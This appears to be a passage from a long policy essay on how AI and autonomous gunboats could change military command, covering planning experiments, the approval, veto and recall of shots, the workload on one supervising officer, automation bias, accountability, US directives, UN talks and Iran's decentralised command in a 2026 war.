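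The DASH 2 times come from Major General Robert Claude, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He added that some of the software's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and so harder for a person to catch. However, the Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), puts the software's accuracy on a par with people's. The two accounts can both be true if people also made many mistakes.

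Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read the solutions to one problem. In practice, software would have to choose which few to show, so the officer would depend on it to rank the solutions as well as produce them.

The large gap between software and human planners in the DASH 3 figures, which Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, is between the best of several tools and typical human performance. The organisers also deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the operators under stress, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software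 received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data so that its software could read it. Generating plans was only one of 13 steps towards an order that a force could carry out, and Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

The MASH figure is one captain's account of his team's performance, and the team had a week's practice between the two measurements. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends showed a significant gain in speed but that analysis was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). In the latest DASH, a Space Force officer led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. Edwards reports their view that the two services face the same decision-making problems, but gives no figures for speed or accuracy (*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*,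 2026).

These experiments are good evidence that software can do some planning work very quickly. But none of them compared a headquarters using the tools with a small unit using them, so they provide little evidence about whether AI will move decisions up to headquarters or down to units. The Air Force could test this by giving the same tool to both, varying the quality of the link between them, and recording who made each decision and how well it turned out.

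The US Army War College study *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) looks more closely at how people respond to a machine's plan. In a wargame on 18 July 2025, one team could use Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players realised this thirty minutes into the game, yet one still deferred to the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The delay nearly lost them the game.

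In an exercise on 1 July, student strategists used GPT-4o to work on a US response to a Chinese cyber attack. They ended up with a much less aggressive policy than GPT-4o's first proposal, which suggests that people don't always stick to a machine's first answer. But the students did not raise the question of Taiwan, and it was missing from GPT-4o's answers too. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent. The exercise cannot support such a broad claim, because the students missed Taiwan as well and GPT-4o was already an old model by the time the article appeared.

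Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, but the anchoring they describe, in which a first proposal shapes everything people consider afterwards, is a human weakness that better models will not remove and may worsen by being right more often. Wilcox and Metcalf advise staff to think about a problem before consulting the machine, and to stop using it when they no longer understand their own plan. This advice matters more at headquarters than on a single boat, because a flawed plan that anchors the admiral's staff will reach all ten boats.

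The Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone footage and other data to produce a ranked list of targets for commanders. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it with technology companies through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the subject of CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*. Tech Brew reports that identifying targets took 2,000 intelligence analysts during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and about 20 people in the US operation against Iran, a hundredfold reduction. A retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps described a much smaller reduction. According to Hvylya, citing The Economist, he said Maven let a staff one-tenth the usual size plan a campaign as large as the Iraq War, though he added that the system had since improved.

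The two figures cover different tasks, finding targets in one case and planning an operation in the other. The hundredfold comparison also involves two wars 23 years apart, with different enemies and sensors, so it can't show how much of the saving came from Maven.

Even an accurate figure would fit both predictions. Twenty people at a central headquarters could handle targets for a whole theatre of war, or a much smaller headquarters near the front could fit twenty people and do the work itself. Access to Maven has spread. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a reported 20,000-plus users in May 2025 and calculates, from the growth rate claimed by Palantir, Maven's main software supplier, that there are now roughly 80,000. But a user may only be reading a map, so user counts don't show who can approve a strike.

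### Chinese and Western doctrine

Western doctrine nominally favours moving decisions down to units. NATO defines mission command as centralised intent with decentralised execution. The Defence Horizon Journal essay objects that this wording could mean delegating almost nothing, because even Russia's rigid "detailed command" leaves execution to subordinates. The essay argues that only the intent should be centralised, and that units should be as free as possible to decide how to achieve it.

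China's armed forces have a more collective and centralised tradition. Commanders share authority with political commissars, and Communist Party committees settle major questions. Chinese military newspapers have complained for years about the "five incapables", a slogan for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. A force with such doubts about its officers has an obvious reason to use AI to give headquarters more control. It could instead leave decisions with weak officers and give them software that does the work of a good staff.

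China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon" but did not say whether AI should move decisions up to headquarters or down to units. According to the Defence Horizon Journal essay, some Chinese military thinkers now favour more flexibility and local initiative, supported by new technology. Chinese and American military writing is therefore more alike than the two sides' reputations suggest. Such writing is weak evidence of how Chinese forces would fight, since writers often call for initiative because they see too little of it. The same caution applies to American doctrine, which favours decentralised execution even though the US Air Force still prefers to control air operations from one centre.

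### The US Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The plans so far are mostly about buying equipment and training people, although the name suggests a headquarters that will direct America's drones in battle. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes a body meant to spread robotic systems across the armed forces faster than existing procurement can, with new career paths for the people who operate them. A one-year effort called Project Agincourt is preparing the command.

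The new command will support the existing geographic commands, such as those for the Pacific and the Middle East, according to Ryan's (2026) summary of its founding memorandum. If the ten boats were American, the new command might choose their design, pay for their software and decide how their mechanics are trained. The admiral would still answer to the geographic commander for what the boats did in the strait. Separate Pentagon rules cover which weapons may select targets without an operator.

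Procurement will be only partly centralised. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that the army, navy and other services will keep most of the money and do most of the buying. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component of the command. Hegseth has promised to move "decisions and dollars closer to frontline units", but he was talking about acquisition, so a unit could gain the right to choose its own drones without gaining any new right to fire them.

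The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026) obtained a memorandum of 30 November, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating the commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial working capability. The president can probably create the command under existing law, but some of the budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The approved mission statement also includes delivering "persistent combat power", which is vague enough to allow the command a larger role later.

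Buying decisions can indirectly change who makes battlefield decisions. If the command bought one targeting model for every service's boats, the people who approved that model would set a firing rule for all of them. If it bought boats that accept tasks only from a program ashore, the admiral could not hand five of them to the officer on the patrol ship, even if doctrine recommended it.

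## What a commander can still see, stop and answer for

The admiral answers for what happens in the strait, no matter how much the people who bought and programmed the ten boats decided in advance. Whether this is fair, and whether it protects anybody, depends on what the admiral and the watch officer can do about a particular shot. They can influence a shot in four ways: limits set before the boats sail, approval, veto and recall.

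### Limits, approval, veto and recall

Limits restrict the boats in advance by area, time and type of target. The admiral might let them fire only inside a box three miles by two, only between 2200 and 0600, and only at fast craft that have ignored a warning. These limits take none of the watch officer's time during the night and need no link once the boats have their orders. But the admiral must judge beforehand what else will be in the box. A limit on area also depends on the boat knowing where it is, so an enemy who feeds it false satellite-navigation signals can in effect move the box.

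Approval and veto come next, once boat 4 has found a target. Under approval, the boat waits for the officer to agree before it fires, while under veto it announces the shot and fires unless the officer stops it. Recall comes later and withdraws permission from a boat that has already begun to act, for example by calling boat 4 back from a chase or ordering all ten boats to cease fire. It cannot stop a shell already fired, and the officer will use it only after noticing that something is going wrong.

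| Form of control | What the person must know | When the person must act | Link needed | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | What is likely to be in the area, and for how long | Before the boats sail | None during the action | The boat acts within the limits |
| Approval | Enough about this vessel to judge it | Before the attacker is in range | Both ways, before the shot | The boat holds fire |
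| Veto | The same, and that a countdown has begun | Before the countdown ends | Both ways, during the countdown | The boat fires |
| Recall | What the boats are doing now | Before the next shot | Both ways, throughout the action | The boat carries on |

The watch officer judges the same thing from the same picture under approval and veto, but a slow answer endangers the tanker under approval and the people in the skiff under veto. If boat 4 gave 10 seconds' notice before firing, the officer's objection would typically arrive 10 seconds after the shot, given the 20-second cycle from the earlier comparison of delays. A 60-second countdown would give the officer time to object, but an attacker moving at 20 metres a second would cover 1,200 metres in that time.

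The admiral can combine approval, veto, recall and limits on area and hours. The boats might need approval to fire at any vessel with people aboard, but be allowed to fire at uncrewed attackers unless a person vetoes it. The limits would apply in both cases. This combination is less robust than it looks, because jamming removes approval, veto and recall together and leaves only the limits.

### Command by negation

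Since the 1980s, US Navy commanders have been able to let their captains act on their own initiative, subject to a veto. Before then, the officer in command of a group of ships coordinated it centrally. Airborne radar, undersea listening arrays and satellites began to supply more information than one officer could handle, and better communications made it practical to give captains more freedom. Under the resulting practice, called command by negation, a captain reports an intended action with the word "UNODIR", short for "unless otherwise directed", and then goes ahead. The superior steps in only to object.

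This is a good precedent for a veto over some of the boats' actions, but it does not prove that a veto would work for all of them. If boat 4 announces that it is leaving the patrol line to look at a contact four miles away, the watch officer has several minutes to read the message and call the boat back. A captain's reported actions often unfold at about that pace, but a burst of gunfire is much faster.

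Captains also choose what to report and how. A captain who has doubts about a contact can mention them, or drop the "unless otherwise directed" and ask. Software will announce a routine change of course and a shot at a doubtful vessel in the same format unless somebody designs it to do otherwise. When the admiral stays silent, the captain who acted still answers for the action, but if the watch officer stays silent and boat 4 fires, there is nobody at the scene to answer for it.

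### The load on one approving officer

Suppose that checking whether a boat may fire takes the officer 30 seconds on average, longer than the 6 seconds allowed earlier for choosing which boat to send. The officer can then handle two cases a minute. If λ cases arrive each minute, the average time from request to answer, in minutes, is

1 / (2 − λ).

| Cases per minute (λ) | Share of the time the officer is busy | Average time to an answer | Answers that take more than a minute |
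|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 minute | 37% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 2 minutes | 61% |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5 minutes | 82% |
| 1.9 | 95% | 10 minutes | 90% |
| 2 | 100% | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

The last column shows the results for a veto with a 60-second countdown. At 1.8 cases a minute, boats would fire in 82 per cent of cases before the officer had finished with them, and all of those shots would still count as supervised under the rules. This assumes that the officer keeps working through the queue in order, including cases whose countdown has run out.

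Command by negation works with people partly because they send fewer messages than machines do. If ten captains each report four intended actions an hour, the commander receives 40 reports an hour, and the average wait for an answer is 45 seconds. If ten uncrewed boats each send a report every six minutes, the commander receives 100 an hour, and the average wait rises to three minutes.

The formula comes from the queueing model used earlier for delays. It assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate and that decision times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. It also assumes that one officer, who never gets tired, takes cases one at a time in order of arrival, that nobody withdraws a request, and that the load has lasted long enough for the queue to settle. If every decision took exactly 30 seconds, the average time from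 request to decision at 1.8 cases a minute would fall from 5 minutes to 2 minutes 45 seconds, but the queue would still grow without limit at two cases a minute.

Attackers are unlikely to arrive independently, which lengthens the wait for the officer's answer. If ten appear together, the officer answers the last request after five minutes. An attacker first recognised at 3,000 metres comes within range of a tanker in 145 seconds, so the officer can answer only four of the ten requests in time.

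At 1.8 cases a minute, a second officer sharing the queue would cut the average response time from 5 minutes to about 38 seconds. One officer working alone could cut it to about 27 seconds by spending 15 seconds on each case instead of 30. A supervisor who sees only the response times can't tell whether the officer has become more skilful or has stopped looking.

### Automation bias

An officer under that pressure has an obvious reason to accept what the software proposes. Automation bias would incline the officer to accept it even without the pressure.

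Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. They could then receive advice from a human analyst or an AI system and change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn varied the difficulty of the task and how competent they said the adviser was. Both affected the results, as did participants' general trust in AI.

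The experiment's main finding was that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little experience relied on it too much. The effect levelled off among those who knew most. If officers follow the same pattern, a two-day course on the boats' software might lead a wary officer to rely on it too much. That is an extrapolation, because the experiment compared people who already differed in what they knew and did not train anyone. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives were at stake.

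Newer evidence from people closer to the job is limited. In the US Army War College wargame, a player kept deferring to a plan that the team knew was flawed, but the wargame involved only one team and one plan.

Even modest deference to the software can remove most of the benefit of a human check. Suppose the software wrongly proposes to fire in 1 case out of 100, and an officer who examines a proposal properly catches 80 per cent of such errors. Properly examining every proposal reduces the errors to 1 in 500, but examining only one in ten and clicking through the rest reduces them only to about 1 in 109.

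One remedy is to have the officer identify the vessel before the screen shows the software's answer, as the participants in the experiment did. But if this adds 10 seconds to each case, the officer can handle only 1.5 cases a minute, and at one arrival a minute the average time to an answer doubles from one minute to two. The admiral would have to accept slower protection for the tanker, send the boats to fewer places, or assign more officers. Calling for "more human oversight" without choosing one of these options makes the officer rush each case.

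### Control or command

Campaigners have long asked for "meaningful human control" of weapons. The phrase has no agreed definition, and the UN's group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Hepworth and colleagues propose a larger change, to "meaningful human command". They argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and a person who micromanages them. In their view, as machines take on more, the person's role moves from controlling to commanding, and a standard written for the old role holds the force back.

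The argument draws on Australian doctrine, under which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and makes decisions and leads. None of this requires the admiral to watch every shot. The queue gives the argument some support, since an officer who formally controls every shot but finishes reviewing fewer than one in five before the boat fires has very little real control. The admiral may exercise more judgement in an afternoon spent deciding where the boats may fire, and at what, than the officer does in a night of reviewing individual shots.

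The objection is that the phrase "human command" relabels a loss of control. If a company cannot build a link that survives jamming, a force that has promised human control over each shot must keep its boats in port or make them hold fire when the link fails. A force that has promised human command can still send them out to fire, because the admiral set the aim and the limits and accepted the risk in advance. The boats and the danger to the fishing fleet are the same in both cases.

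When the admiral stops directing boat 4, nobody at the scene can refuse to fire, as a human subordinate could, so comparing the boats with human subordinates doesn't answer this. Making accountability part of command means somebody must explain the shot afterwards. That may make the admiral more careful beforehand, but it gives nobody the means to stop the shot.

"Command" would be a useful standard if it required the admiral to state which of the four forms of control applies to each kind of decision, and to show that the people involved have the information, time and communications link that form requires. "Control" would need the same requirements, because without them a force could claim command or control over boats that nobody can stop.

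### Who answers for a mistake

At 0200 boat 4 sinks a fishing vessel inside the box. The watch officer had 60 seconds to object but was still dealing with an earlier case. Those who might have to answer for the sinking include the officer, the admiral, whoever decided that one officer was enough, the testers, the company that trained the model and the officials who approved it.

The law of war applies to this shot as it would to any other. Those who plan an attack must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that these duties are difficult to apply because the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, when or where, as with the admiral, who authorised a class of shots without considering this one.

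Criminal law has trouble assigning blame when an autonomous weapon kills civilians by mistake. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates, but software cannot commit a crime. If an autonomous boat harms fishermen and nobody intended it or was reckless, there may be no crime for which to try the admiral, although the state that sent the boat may still owe compensation. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026), a joint statement published before the latest UN talks, lists the erosion of accountability among its main concerns. The risk is real, but human forces also kill civilians by mistake without anyone committing a crime, so the important question is whether delegating decisions to machines makes such cases more common or harder to investigate.

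Military discipline reaches further than criminal law, because a commander can lose a post for poor judgement, but it can also punish the wrong person. The watch officer is the easiest to blame, as the last human in the sequence. Yet at 1.8 cases a minute, even a diligent officer would miss most of the countdowns, so punishing this one would be unfair. Responsibility fits better with whoever set the countdown and the staffing, because that person had the time and information to work out the queue beforehand. If that was the admiral, the admiral should answer for it, but if the navy supplied one officer and refused a second, responsibility lies higher up the chain of command.

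A fair inquiry needs records of what boat 4's sensors detected, which version of the model it was running, what probability it assigned to the vessel being civilian, and what the officer's screen displayed at the time. If the boat stores these records only on board, they will be lost if it sinks. Investigators should also look at near misses. When a boat almost fires at a fishing vessel, that is a warning, and an admiral who ignores it has a much weaker excuse if a boat later does fire at one.

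### American rules

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though many people believe it requires one. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the previous version did neither, and the 2023 revision did not change this.

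The directive is more specific about limits and recall than about approval. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input. Operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Its designers must provide feedback on its status and make its technology and data sources open to audit. The directive sets no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise and no minimum time for that person to object.

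Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Two exceptions are relevant to the strait. One covers weapons that defend uncrewed vessels against "materiel targets" under an operator's supervision. The other covers supervised local defence of crewed vessels against sudden or massed attacks by materiel targets. Ten boats working under veto against uncrewed explosive craft could plausibly avoid the senior review. A skiff with people in it is harder to describe as materiel. Both exceptions also require supervision, and an officer who reaches a case after its countdown has ended is not really supervising it.

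An approved weapon requires a new review if a substantial change to its algorithms takes it outside the original approval. If headquarters sends all ten boats a new targeting model overnight, somebody must decide whether the change is substantial, and a force in combat will be inclined to decide that it isn't.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) says that officials applying the directive tend to look for the autonomous weapon in the thing that flies or explodes, although software elsewhere may select the target. In the strait, a review of boat 4 and its gun could miss the program ashore that selects its targets. CSIS would extend the definition to any software that selects and engages targets without further human intervention. That is sensible, but CSIS also writes that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include a program that only ranks vessels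 for the officer to consider. Such programs deserve scrutiny because of automation bias, but three senior officials could not review all of them. A House subcommittee is separately interested in software that influences targeting and planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered that Directive 3000.09 be updated by 3 September and reviewed every year after that. The memorandum also calls for AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor their operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". This describes recall, so a boat could meet the requirement even if nobody had approved its shot or had time to veto it. The memorandum keeps commanders accountable at every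 level, but it does so in a sentence about obligations on free speech, surveillance and privacy, which does not settle who answers for the fishing vessel.

No revised directive had become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, though the Pentagon may have changed its policy without publishing the change. In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had objected to the haste. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause such incidents, hoping that host countries would then expel American forces. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he asked for answers by 26 June.

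The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Bloomberg News, which obtained the document, reports that it contrasts current practice, in which a person initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The document also says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon replied that it "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

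The two statements are compatible if the reply describes the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. The reply also leaves open which decisions are critical. "Monitoring" is even vaguer, since it could mean having ample time to stop boat 4 from firing or only watching it fire. The doctrine warns against relying on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area. So the admiral would be just as responsible but have less ability to exercise that responsibility.

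Anthropic, which supplies AI to the Pentagon, refused this year to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that the models were not reliable enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside such weapons. The June memorandum requires that no company be able to disable or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the ten boats were American, the admiral would not have to worry about a supplier switching them off during an attack, but the supplier also could not intervene on its own authority if it found a dangerous fault in the model.

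KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, which surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, although guidance from 2021 encourages it. Four said their project's requirements did not align with that guidance. The sample is tiny and some projects were at an early stage, but uncertainty about who will monitor a system makes it harder to plan for veto or recall. The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February.

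A Senate committee proposed firmer rules in a draft defence bill in June. According to Liang (2026), *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill would require supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or end an action, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. These provisions would give an inquiry into boat 4 much of what it needs. The watch officer might still not have enough time to intervene, because a system can provide a way to do so that one overloaded person seldom manages to use. The House version of the bill is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. In mid-November Congress had still not agreed on a final text, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain.

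### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few countries can block a proposal that most support. Their expert group still agreed this year on elements of a possible instrument, but left open whether it would be binding.

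A review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 with a mandate for two more years of work on autonomous weapons. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "develop" an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the expert group may still recommend a binding protocol and that the UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported negotiations a month earlier.

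The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under such a treaty, the boats could probably still fire on uncrewed explosive craft, subject to restrictions. A crewed skiff would be harder to classify, because the software would identify a boat but the shot would kill the people in it. Negotiators would have to decide whether that counts as targeting people. Their decision would determine whether the admiral may use veto against such a skiff. Any resulting protocol would bind only the states that join it.

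## Acting when headquarters is out of reach

Approval, veto and recall all need a working link. An enemy can cut it by jamming the radio or destroying the headquarters ashore, so an admiral who expects to lose contact with the boats must settle some decisions before they sail. Pre-delegation means giving a subordinate authority in advance to act under stated conditions. Without it, one jammer or one missile could leave all ten boats unable to use their weapons.

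Any pre-delegated order involves a choice about whether a boat that hears nothing from headquarters should hold fire or carry on. If the admiral doesn't make that choice, whoever wrote the boat's software already has. The boat also can't tell why it hears nothing. The enemy may be jamming the signal, the boat's aerial may be broken, or the watch officer may have nothing to send. Headquarters may also have been destroyed, in which case perhaps nobody is left with the authority to change the order.

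A rough calculation can help the admiral decide whether boat 4 should carry on or hold fire by default. Let p be the probability that the admiral would still want boat 4 to fire, L the harm if it wrongly holds fire, and W the harm if it wrongly fires. Carrying on is the better default if pL is greater than (1 − p)W, which means that p must exceed W / (L + W). If wrongly firing is nine times as harmful as wrongly holding fire, carrying on is better only if the admiral is more than 90 per cent sure that the order will still be right. That confidence should fall through the night if diplomats are close to a ceasefire. The boat has no information about the negotiations, so the admiral has to guess beforehand how long the order will stay right.

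### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and must never work otherwise, and a failure of either kind would do enormous harm. Measures that help with one requirement tend to weaken the other, a difficulty the political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never" problem in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). A lock that opens only with a code from higher command stops a rogue officer, but it also stops a loyal one if everyone who holds the code is dead. Giving officers the code in advance solves that problem, but then the lock no longer stops a rogue officer.

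President Dwight Eisenhower gave more weight to "always". He authorised pre-delegation in 1957, and by the end of 1959 a few senior commanders had instructions that let them use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach the president. By 1968 there were also instructions for an attack in which the president was dead or missing. According to notes of a White House meeting that October, these called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. President Lyndon Johnson agreed to change the instructions so that the response could be limited to the country that attacked and a conventional attack would not bring a nuclear reply. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, published the notes in 2012.

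The Soviet Union and China had been quarrelling openly for years by then, but the instructions still treated them as one enemy and would have taken effect if no word had come from the president. A gunboat can do far less damage than a nuclear bomber, so the admiral can lean further towards "always". But an order can go out of date within hours in the strait.

### Iran's mosaic defence

Iran prepared its human commanders for the same situation, and the 2026 war tested those preparations. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which protects Iran's ruling system and is separate from the regular army, formalised its "mosaic defence" in 2005. (The American mosaic design described earlier is unrelated.) *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) likens it to mission command. The Guards had watched Iraq's army collapse in 2003 and wanted each province to be able to defend itself.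 Since a reorganisation around 2009, each of the 31 provinces has had its own Guards headquarters and chain of command, according to RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*.

Iran's leaders also planned for their own deaths. Before the war, the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, named four layers of successors for each military and government post he personally appointed people to. He also authorised a small circle of confidants to make decisions if nobody could reach him, according to a New York Times report summarised in Khaleej Times' *Khamenei tasks Larijani to run Iran in case of attacks or assassination*. After the war began, a deputy defence minister said that commanders throughout the structure had named successors three ranks deep.

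American and Israeli strikes on 28 February killed Khamenei. The Middle East Institute's *After Khamenei, Iran enters its most uncertain transition since 1979* records that they also killed the chief of the armed forces general staff, the head of the Guards, the defence minister and the secretary of the Defence Council. Iran's forces kept fighting despite these losses, firing 137 missiles and 209 drones towards the United Arab Emirates that day and attacking Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours.

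It is less clear that the 31 provincial commands deserve the credit. Farzin Nadimi, a defence specialist whom RFE/RL interviewed, said their purpose was to help local Guards and militia resist an invasion, which had not happened. Iran's ballistic missiles belong to the Guards' Aerospace Force, a national branch, according to NESA Center's *Constrained Shield* (2026). Business Today's *31 autonomous war units* (2026) nonetheless described provincial commanders who could decide to launch missiles themselves. Missile crews may well have had pre-delegated orders too, but that would be separate from the provincial arrangement, and the public evidence for it comes mostly from Iranian officials.

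### Strikes that the leaders disowned

On 1 March drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. The Jerusalem Post reported that one struck a building where foreign workers lived and injured a person. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera that the attack "was not our choice". He said that military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were following general instructions given in advance. Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the government had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets. If so, the units were not completely isolated, unless that warning was part of the advance instructions.

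Officials handled other strikes differently. When Turkey intercepted a missile on 4 March and Azerbaijan reported drones at an airport a day later, the head of Iran's armed forces denied that Iran was responsible, rather than blaming a unit that had lost contact. On 7 March, President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to neighbouring countries. According to MIA's *Iranian president apologizes for strikes on neighbouring countries* (2026), he said the forces had been "leaderless" after their commanders' deaths and had acted on their own.

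Araghchi, the foreign minister, claimed that units were following instructions given in advance, which would make their leaders responsible for whatever those instructions allowed. The president claimed that units were acting on their own initiative, in which case they may have done something no leader wanted. Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026) argues against the president's version, because such large attacks on several countries within hours looked planned. That argument is persuasive against the president's version but does not count against Araghchi's, since leaders can write a plan months ahead and let their own deaths trigger it.

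Both men also had reasons to say what they said, whether or not it was true. Blaming isolated units might preserve relations with Oman and the Gulf states. Advertising the decentralised system was a way to tell the United States and Israel that killing more leaders would achieve little. The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'* quotes Araghchi's boast that the system "enables us to decide when – and how – war will end", but his government would have had trouble deciding this if the units were beyond its reach.

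Pezeshkian's apology came with an order to stop attacking neighbours unless attacks on Iran came from their territory. Only hours before the apology, missiles and drones had disrupted Dubai's airport and targeted a Saudi oil facility. A military spokesman then confused the message by saying that Iran had hit only countries that helped America. The strikes continued, and the president retreated from his remarks the next day after criticism from hardliners, according to The New Arab's *Iran's Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash* (2026).

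Cut-off units may have missed the president's order, but a simpler explanation is that the Guards received it and ignored it. They had answered only to Khamenei, according to the Associated Press in OPB's *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026). In the first week, six Iranian and regional sources told Reuters that the Guards were now involved in every major decision, The Jerusalem Post reported. The same Reuters article left open whether increasingly wild attacks on civilian targets in the Gulf came from failing command or a deliberate strategy. By late April, decisions rested firmly with the Guards, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Iran's Guards seize wartime power, blunting supreme leader's role* (2026).

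Duqm is therefore the best candidate for a pre-delegated strike that the leadership regretted, and even that case depends on the foreign minister's word.

### Getting a dispersed force to stop

The ceasefire of 8 April is a better test, because both sides' leaders had agreed to it. TWZ's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026) reports that Iran had warned the day before that word would take time to reach its units. At least one American B-52 bomber returned to its base in England with its weapons still under its wings, apparently because headquarters had recalled it while the crew could still receive orders.

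Iran's fire did not stop as cleanly. After the ceasefire announcement, Israel and four Gulf states warned of incoming missiles. The fire paused and then resumed. Kuwait reported 28 drones and severe damage to three power and desalination plants, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S., Israel and Iran agree to a two-week ceasefire but attacks resume* (2026).

Poor communications are a plausible cause. At a briefing that morning, transcribed in CNN's *Pentagon Gives Update on Iran War After Ceasefire Reached* (2026), the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that Iranian forces "can't really talk and coordinate" and might still shoot here and there. He mocked the problem, advising Iran to find a carrier pigeon to tell its remote troops to stop, but American bombing had helped to create it. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dan Caine, said that American forces had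 destroyed more than 2,000 command-and-control nodes. A side that wants its enemy to stop fighting at a set time has a reason to leave the enemy some way of passing on the order.

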